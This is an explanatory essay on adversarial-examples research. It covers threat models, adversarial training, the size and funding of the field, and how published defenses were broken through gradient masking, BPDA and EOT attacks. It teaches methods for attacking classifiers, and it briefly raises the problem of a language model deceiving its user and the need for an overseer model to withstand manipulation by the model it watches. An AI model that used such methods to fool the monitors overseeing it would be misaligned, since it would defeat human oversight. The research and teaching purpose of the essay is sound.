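# The adversarial-examples research boom: does work on robustness reduce risk from advanced AI?

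## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to prioritize robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, uses a photograph of a tabby cat as an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) recognizes the cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

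Carlini points out that nobody gains anything by making a network label a picture of a cat as guacamole. This kind of error drew attention because it looked so unlike human error and because its discoverers could produce it in every network they tried.

Robustness is a model's ability to withstand such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, uses the word more broadly, to include resistance to tampering with training data and to attempts to extract private information. The research boom after 2014 mostly concerned a narrower problem, in which the model is already trained and the attacker can change only its inputs.

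### What a claim of robustness has to state

No model can withstand an attacker who is allowed to do anything. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of guacamole, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, covers each of these parts. Some attackers will settle for any wrong answer, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, needs the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless. A "white-box" attacker can read every parameter of the model, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it queries and see the answers. The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, a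 rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. An attack that uses this knowledge to target a particular defense is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and his co-authors think a test without one has very little value.

Researchers usually limit the attacker's changes with a number, ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget. An altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input and D is some measure of the distance between the two inputs. For images, researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single input value, written L∞. Much of the field's work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. This lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

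Another common measure, the L2 distance, is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the same budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. For example, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of a thousand pixels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still judge the input correctly. A small ε is a convenient way to ensure this, but it leaves out many possible attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition of adversarial examples in the literature and preferred a broader one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Their examples include people who illegally stream a pay-per-view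 boxing match and crop the picture to get past a copyright filter. The cropping is obvious, but the viewers don't mind. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-budget threat models are "highly limited" but defend them on the grounds that the problem is well defined and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when someone attacks each input within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same budget for both attacks, the network's accuracy was 56.1% against a simple one-step attack and 45.8% against a stronger twenty-step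 attack. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack can lower it. Measuring clean accuracy takes only a sample of test images, but measuring robust accuracy exactly would require a search through every allowed change to each image, which is usually infeasible.

### The papers of 2013 and 2014

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the boom. By 2004, security researchers were writing about spammers who evade filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) turned such evasion into a general procedure. The attacker computes how the classifier's score changes with each input feature (the gradient), moves the input in the direction that lowers the score, and stops at a fixed maximum distance.

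They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which count how often about a hundred keywords appear in each file. It is easy to add objects to a PDF but hard to remove them without corrupting the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files.

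Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade in these tests because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the malicious file toward the typical harmless file, the attack started moving again. Researchers later saw many cases like this, where the errors are still there but the attack can't find them, and named the effect gradient masking.

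Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and brought the problem to image recognition. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. With changes the eye could barely detect, they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label every picture they displayed "ostrich".

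They also found that the examples carried over from one network to another. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Examples made for one network raised the error rate to 26.2% on a differently sized network trained on the same half, and to 5.9% on a network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength produced errors of 2 to 3%, roughly what the networks got wrong anyway. When they enlarged the adversarial changes by about another 40% on average, these error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the enlarged size still had almost no effect. An attacker could therefore build an attack on one model and use it, with varying success, on another that he had never seen.

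### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues did not know why this happened but suspected that adversarial examples lay in rare pockets of inputs that ordinary test data never includes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that does not require a deep network.

Take a linear classifier, the simplest kind. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero:

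$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

An attacker who may change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score, so the total drop is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of inputs.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072. Let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.0314, and let the average weight be 0.01. A single input value can shift the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, about 0.0003. All of them together shift it by

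$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

Now suppose the changes have the same size but random signs. Some raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The average shift is zero. The typical shift (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so that, if all the weights are equally large, it comes to

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

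If the weights differ in size, the random shift is somewhat larger, but the conclusion is the same. If a classifier gives an image a score of 0.5 in favor of "cat", the attacker can erase that score. Random changes would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from their average to do the same, which will never happen in practice.

The attacker's advantage over chance is √n, which is about 55 here and about 388 for a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. More detailed inputs therefore give the attacker a larger advantage, even when each change stays just as small. This is also why a model can perform well on noisy pictures for years without anyone noticing the problem.

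Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost linearly over short distances, because engineers build them that way to make training easier. The gradient then plays the same role as the weights in a linear model. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient once and moves each input value by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. On MNIST, with ε set to 0.25 and pixel values ranging from 0 to 1, this single step made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

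It is less certain how far the linear account explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which networks were markedly less linear on the straight path from an image to its adversarial version than on a path in a random direction. The linear account requires the opposite. Mądry and colleagues likewise found successful attacks that ran against the gradient at the original image. The arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds, and the one-step attack works whatever the reason. But why deep networks fail was still an open question years after the attacks had become routine.

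### Training against the attack

An obvious remedy for a model that fails on attacked inputs is to add such inputs to its training data, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. The error stayed between 86% and 91%, as expected, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

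Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when an attacker has changed each input to make its loss as large as the budget allows.

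The inner part, the maximum, is the attack. Mądry's group used projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps. For CIFAR-10, the attack started from a random point within the budget of 8 and took seven steps of size 2, each in the direction that raised the loss. If a step went over the budget, the attack moved the image back to the nearest allowed point. The outer part, the minimum, is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacked image, with its correct label, instead of the original. The attack then starts again on the next batch of images, against the updated weights. Each batch needs about eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the training step, where normal training needs one.

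A small loss for every allowed change would guarantee that no allowed attack could succeed. But seven steps find a bad point within the budget, not necessarily the worst one. The researchers restarted their attack from 100,000 random positions around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, which suggests that worse points are at least hard to find. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

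Unlike adversarial training, a certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an experiment, which can only show that a specific attack failed to find such a change. The proof is short for the linear classifier above. No allowed change can move the score by more than 0.96, so any image whose score is further than that from zero is safe.

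### Ranking robustness against other problems

To prioritize robustness is to give it researchers, money and computing power that could have gone to something else. That is a stronger claim than saying that the work is interesting or useful. One common way to compare problems, which grew up in the effective altruism movement (people who try to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good), uses three criteria. Importance is how much it would help to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little work the problem gets already, and tractability is how much progress extra work buys. One can write them so that they multiply:

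$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{extra work}} = \frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% growth of field}} \times \frac{\text{\% growth of field}}{\text{extra work}}$$

The factors on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The result on the left is the marginal value, which is the benefit of the next unit of effort rather than the average benefit of all effort so far. A hundred more papers would double a field of 100 papers but enlarge a field of 10,000 by only 1%. They would be more valuable in the larger field only if its importance multiplied by its tractability were more than a hundred times that of the smaller field. This rule is rough because it is based on the assumption that progress follows a field's percentage growth. Someone who picks a better question may still make easy progress in a crowded field where most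 people have worked on the wrong one.

Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why robustness might be important. Some systems have real adversaries, such as spammers and malware authors. The gap between human and machine performance under attack also measures how far machine perception is from human level. The reason most relevant to advanced AI is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for the failure might find it quickly. If a capable adversary tries and fails to make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance. In his talk, Carlini extends this argument to a language model that might happen upon a way to deceive its user.

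The adversarial-examples field is in some respects an unusually good test of robustness as a research priority. Researchers could state the goal in one line, check a defense automatically, and compare results on shared data. By Carlini's count, they wrote more than 9,000 papers. He says he can tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works, but doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. If a large effort achieved little under such conditions, one should expect less from extra work on versions of the problem that are harder to state and check.

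The inference is weaker if the field chose the wrong task. Carlini acknowledges that the task may have been too hard, since researchers usually assume an attacker who has full access to the model and can change any pixel. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most defense papers studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. Neither failure nor success at such a game provides much evidence about whether robustness is attainable where people need it.

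The case for prioritizing robustness would be stronger if extra work had steadily raised robust accuracy, or if methods developed on the benchmarks had gone on to protect deployed systems and language models. It would be weaker if robust accuracy had stalled despite many more papers, or if the gains held only for the exact perturbation budget used in training. It also depends on who else would do the work, because a grant adds little to a field that universities and companies already fill without it.

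Slow progress alone is not enough reason to give a problem low priority. Suppose solving one problem would prevent 1,000 units of harm and a year of work has a 1% chance of solving it, while solving another would prevent 20 units and a year of work has a 25% chance. The expected benefit of a year's work is 10 units for the harder problem and 5 for the easier one, even though work on the harder problem will usually fail to solve it. Why progress is slow also matters. If the problem is simply hard, the next paper will probably achieve as little as the last one did, but if past work was badly aimed, better-aimed work could be worth far more than the past average.

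Carlini advises people who work on AI alignment to choose problems that do not contain adversarial examples as a special case, because otherwise "you're going to lose." That is good advice when they have the choice. They may not have it if their safety plan relies on one model to oversee another, because the overseer has to withstand manipulation by the model it watches, even though research on this has been slow.

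## How large did the field become, and why did it grow?

The usual measure of the field's size is Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on arXiv, a website where machine learning researchers post their work, often before review. Carlini (2018), a reading guide for newcomers, links to the list and calls it "unfiltered". The list had just over 1,000 entries when he last updated the guide in November 2019, and more than 9,000 by the time of his 2024 talk. It stopped at 13,697 in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced an automatic continuation.

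The continuation at Waseda University added another 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, including 226 from August 2026. Together, the two lists hold about 16,500. Carlini's list grew by roughly 2,200 papers a year between late 2019 and its end, and the continuation by about 2,900 a year. The lists select papers differently, so the increase is only approximate, but there is no sign of a large decline in these counts.

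### What the counts include

The software that selects papers for the continuation compares the words in each new paper with those in Carlini's entries, estimates how likely the paper is to belong among them, and keeps every paper that scores 40% or more. In a test on papers the software had not seen, a paper from the list outscored one from outside it in 99.8% of random pairs. The continuation could still include many false entries, because unrelated papers vastly outnumber related ones. If 1% of 100,000 unrelated papers reached the cutoff, they would add 1,000 false entries.

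The entries for August 2026 include attacks on image classifiers, jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), backdoors planted in training data, and a study of how to hijack robots with instructions on a piece of paper. One paper is about disguising traffic on the Tor anonymity network. Another, judging by its title, uses machine learning to detect attacks on websites and does not study attacks on machine learning. Many of these papers fit a broad definition of adversarial examples, but the total of 16,500 is not a count of papers on small changes to images.

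A separate count gives a similar order of magnitude. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published defenses on their own, started with about 612,000 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. A simple classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might be about adversarial examples, and a language model cut them further to 1,652 that might be about defenses. The researchers then reviewed these by hand and kept 211 that certainly proposed a defense, came with code and differed enough from one another. The other papers may still have value, since many defenses have no public code or resemble one already in the set. Still, the distinct defenses that an outsider can readily test amount to about 2% of the roughly 10,000 papers that might be about adversarial examples.

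Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 mainly about attacks and 518 mainly about defenses. These totals depend partly on which reviews were chosen. One review of attacks on models whose workings the attacker cannot see cites 34 attack papers for every defense paper, while reviews of particular defense methods cite more defense papers than attack papers.

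The conferences show the same split. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from three years at six leading venues. About 74% of the papers at machine learning venues dealt with defenses, compared with 40% at computer vision venues. Zhang likewise found slightly more defenses than attacks at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and almost five attacks per defense at CVPR, its counterpart in computer vision.

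A good attack paper can be valuable because it shows that a defense does not work, but it does not make any model more robust. The total number of papers is therefore a poor estimate of how many times people tried to solve the problem. The total also includes many defense papers on arXiv that, Carlini writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving*, have obvious flaws and never get accepted anywhere.

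### Robustness as a share of AI safety research

This work's share of AI safety research depends mostly on how one defines safety. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the center's map of science, which groups papers by their citations. They defined safety research as technical work to identify and avoid unintended AI behavior, and looked for three kinds: robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a model learn its goal, usually from people). Eight groups of papers qualified.

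The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, uses a broader definition that covers any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This explicitly includes research on adversarial examples, biased decisions, explanations of a model's output and ordinary testing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports the results of a classifier trained on that definition.

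*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a narrower definition. It reserves the label "AI safety" for work on frontier models and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and puts reliability in a separate class. The post used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019.

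| Count | Period | Safety papers | Safety's share of AI papers | Robustness's share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | up to 2021 | 15,197 | under 1% | 40% |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | perhaps 20% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% | 13% |

The 40% comes from three groups totaling 6,154 papers. The largest, with 4,406, is almost entirely about adversarial examples and makes up 29% of the safety total. Every group contains some irrelevant papers, and correcting for this with Toner and Acharya's estimates raises robustness to about 45%. The share would fall if the total included other kinds of safety work. The search also favored adversarial examples over accidental failures, because its terms included "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", which describes a model receiving data unlike its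 training data. That phrase was left out because researchers throughout machine learning use it.

The 20% share of ETO's count is a rough estimate from dividing the more than 9,000 entries on Carlini's list in 2024 by ETO's 45,000 safety articles. The two sources cover different publications and slightly different years, so the true share could be well above or below 20%.

The 13% in the last row is 298 papers, and it almost certainly leaves out most of the work on image classifiers. By this definition, the three conferences accepted only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021. The 2021 survey found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defenses from roughly the same years, and machine learning venues published them almost as often as vision venues did. That would be close to 200 papers at machine learning venues, about three times as many as the whole safety category, so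 most of them must have been classified as something other than safety. Even without them, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023.

So adversarial robustness was a large part of safety research for years, if it counts as safety research at all. It was still a very small part of AI research. Toner and Acharya's three robustness groups amount to about 0.3% of the 1.9 million papers in their AI groups, and the 10,000 papers in *AutoAdvExBench* are about 1.6% of the arXiv papers its authors started from. But the marginal value of more work depends more on the absolute number of papers than on either share.

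### Why it grew

The best-documented reason for the growth is surprise that deep networks, which seemed so capable, were easy to fool. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on learning systems, criticizes newcomers for dating the field to 2014 and rediscovering what spam researchers already knew, but it attributes the renewed interest to this surprise. Citations fit this account, since the two most cited papers in CSET's robustness groups are the ones in which Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues introduced adversarial examples for neural networks.

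Surprise does not explain the timing well. Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a sharp rise only around 2017. Zhang suggests that standard datasets, clearer threat models and dedicated workshops emerged from 2017 to 2022. These probably made it easier to join the field, but a growing field also produces workshops and datasets, so it is hard to say which came first.

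The field grew partly because machine learning as a whole grew. The three conferences in the LessWrong count accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. AI safety research in general shows a similar pattern. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that the number of safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, yet they made up only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in the later count.

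Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s and had about 5,000 papers in CSET's groups, even though it has no standard attack to run and no agreed score to improve. The convenience of studying adversarial examples can therefore explain only part of the boom.

The field also grew because work on attacks and defenses creates more work of the same kind. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, describes an "arms race" in which every new defense prompts better attacks. Each round can produce at least two papers, one that proposes a defense and one that breaks it.

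Zhang argues that attack papers are easier to write than defense papers. An attack has to succeed only once, on one version of one model, while people expect a defense to hold against every attack. Each new model is also a new target. As evidence, Zhang cites a neighboring topic, where the release of the GPT models led to a surge of papers on how to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The argument fits security and computer vision conferences better than the main machine learning conferences, where Zhang counted fewer attack papers than defense papers.

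Other likely reasons follow from how the experiments work, although no one has shown how much they influenced researchers' choices:

- The experiments are cheap. A university group can train a classifier on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures without a large budget.
- Gradients make attacks almost automatic. The software that trains a network already computes them, so anyone who can train a classifier can attack it with a few more lines of code.
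- Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is a single number. A paper can claim progress by raising it a point or two, and a reviewer can compare the result with last year's.

Some indirect evidence supports this. DARPA complained in 2019 that much of the work on images used datasets too simple to evaluate large-scale defenses. Two years later, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* noted that most papers on the subject at machine learning venues still tested their ideas on vision models. This pattern would be expected if researchers chose convenient experiments, but also if they only wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. Ease also explains the attacks better than the defenses, since adversarial training takes far more computation than normal training.

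Adversarial examples also appealed to two communities, AI safety and AI security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as concerned mainly with the harm a system does to the world, often by accident, and AI security as concerned with protecting the system from attackers. An altered stop sign is a problem for both. When DARPA (2019) announced its program against deliberate deception, it gave the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". Both communities evidently publish this kind of work, since Zhang's sample, which also covers privacy, includes 279 papers from security venues and 629 from AI venues.

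Researchers could call their work on adversarial examples safety research and still be ineligible for some safety funding. The US National Science Foundation had a program for safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries, as Qi and colleagues point out.

Toner and Acharya hypothesize, but do not test, that the topic's prestige drew attention away from related problems. If they are right, or if convenience was a large part of the attraction, the number of papers is weak evidence that researchers thought the problem especially important. Funders would also have little reason to pay for more of the convenient papers, which people write anyway, and more reason to pay for the kind researchers avoid.

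### Who paid for the work

With GARD, DARPA tried the second approach. It published its call for proposals on 12 February 2019 and planned 48 months of work in three phases. DARPA wanted a theory of which systems can be defended, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. It excluded proposals aimed only at specific attacks and did not let participants develop new attacks. Teams had to work with images on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and with audio or video.

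The participants included IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies, according to DARPA's *GARD* page, which also links to the testing software they released. Intel and Georgia Tech led another team in what Intel called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Four years at that rate would total $40 million, but the final year's request alone is a weak guide to the program's full budget.

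DARPA's GARD program can't have started the boom, since the number of papers had begun rising sharply about two years before its call for proposals. DARPA described a "rapidly proliferating field" in which researchers were becoming pessimistic about defenses. GARD's rules are better understood as a reaction to the work researchers were already producing.

Philanthropic support for robustness is harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers in the LessWrong count, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. These papers cover all safety topics, and the count misses most work on image classifiers, so 120 could be far above or below the number of robustness papers Open Philanthropy supported. Open Philanthropy seems to have regarded robustness as safety work, because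 Toner and Acharya derived their three categories partly from the example topics for its AI fellowship.

Most safety papers have no visible connection to this kind of money. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available to check, about 600 had a confirmed tie to any of the safety organizations or funders tracked in the count. For 2026, the figure was 150 of 954. The count missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change these results much. Researchers outside the dedicated safety community account for most of the recent growth in safety papers. They probably account for even more of the work on adversarial examples, which has been part of computer vision and computer security research from the start.

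## How were so many published defenses broken?

Many defense papers reported high robust accuracy that disappeared when someone attacked the defense more carefully. Most of these defenses had left the model's errors in place and only made them harder for a standard attack to find. The most common cause was gradient masking, which had already stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack on neural networks in 2013.

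### How rounding can hide errors

Suppose a defense rounds every input value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels before classification, to try to erase the attacker's changes. If the values run from 0 to 1, the levels are 1/7 apart, or about 0.143. If the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, rounding erases most of the changes.

When a defense rounds values, a tiny change in one almost never alters the rounded result, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, then has no direction to move in and stays at its random starting point. It therefore tests the model only on random noise, which does little damage, so the measured robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy.

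The wrong answers are still there. Take the linear classifier from the first section, with 3,072 input values and an average weight of 0.01, and assume that the values lie evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to push each value in whichever direction lowers the score. About 22% of the values (0.031 divided by 0.143) are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it, which makes about 675 values. The other changes have no effect, but each value that crosses moves by a whole level, 0.143 instead of 0.031. The total drop in the score is

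$$675 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

The attacker could achieve the same drop before rounding was added. Rounding lets fewer changes through, but each one has a larger effect, and the two effects cancel out. The defense has raised the measured robust accuracy almost to the clean accuracy without making the classifier any harder to fool.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that defenses can mask gradients in other ways. Some add randomness, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Others pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Designers often damaged the gradient unintentionally while trying to clean up the image.

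### Two ways around a masked gradient

If one step of the defense blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. The image still goes forward through the real defense, rounding included. On the way back, the attacker uses a similar function that has a useful slope. Rounding changes each value only slightly, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier behind it, the attacker uses

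$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

In the linear example, this gradient is the list of weights. The attack pushes every value in the right direction, so the 675 values near a threshold cross it without the attacker having to identify them. In a deep network, the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, their attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

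For a defense that uses randomness, the attacker averages. A step that works against one random version of the model may not work against the next, so the attacker computes the gradient for several versions and moves in the average direction:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Each tᵢ is one random draw of the defense's transformation, and k is the number of draws. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

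One defense that Athalye and colleagues studied resized each photograph at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which cut its accuracy to 32.8%. They wrote that a stronger attack over many more patterns would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 0% by averaging over random patterns, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

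### Defensive distillation and the first detectors

Defensive distillation was an early and prominent case. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each category. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

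In hindsight, that explanation was a reason to doubt the defense. A classifier's last step turns its scores into probabilities, and distillation makes the scores going into this step much larger. If the top score leads the next one by 69, the runner-up gets a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a small change to the image has almost no effect on any of the probabilities. The scores still change, but an attack guided by the probabilities can't use that change.

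Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. On MNIST digits, the modified attack made the network give the wrong answer they chose for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that defensive distillation still stopped two older attacks. The two results are compatible, because a defense can stop every attack in an existing collection and still fail against a slightly different one.

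A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, whether or not the network was distilled. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade the original defense and proposed a repaired version.

By 2017, many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers on this approach. Six worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

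These results mostly measure how much the attacker has to change the image, because an attack with no limit on the changes can always succeed eventually. One detector, a network trained to put adversarial examples in a category of their own, caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks that also targeted the detector always succeeded, and the average L2 change they needed was only 10% larger, 2.26 instead of 2.05.

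Another detector used unusual statistical patterns in the image to identify attacks, and it worked well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in real MNIST digits, while attacks tended to change them slightly. This was a quirk of the dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the detector could not distinguish real images from attacked ones.

One method did better than the others by flagging images whose internal representation in the network was unlike that of the training images. On MNIST, it raised the change needed to fool it from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. But on CIFAR-10, the attacked image was more typical by its measure than the original 80% of the time.

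### Nine defenses in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues then examined the defenses in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The partially defeated defense, which replaces each MNIST image with the closest one a generative model can produce, still had 55% accuracy under attack.

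Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They chose one defense for each idea and settled the list before they knew how the attacks would turn out. By this time most designers had tried to break their own defenses with an adaptive attack, but all thirteen defenses still did worse than claimed. Twelve of the teams replied and confirmed the results.

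The table shows defenses that have both a claimed and a re-evaluated accuracy. The random-resizing defense used ImageNet and the others used CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the ensemble trained for diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Adversarial training? | Claimed robust accuracy | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | no | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
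| PixelDefend (moves images toward more typical ones) | no | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding (turns each value into a row of zeros and ones) | yes | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes (combines several networks) | no | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | no | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | yes | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
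| ME-Net (deletes pixels and reconstructs them) | yes | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | yes | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per category) | yes | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Every defense in the table that kept more than 10% accuracy used adversarial training, and the component it added contributed little or nothing. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained model without it. ME-Net kept 32%, while adversarial training alone achieves more than 40% with the same type of network.

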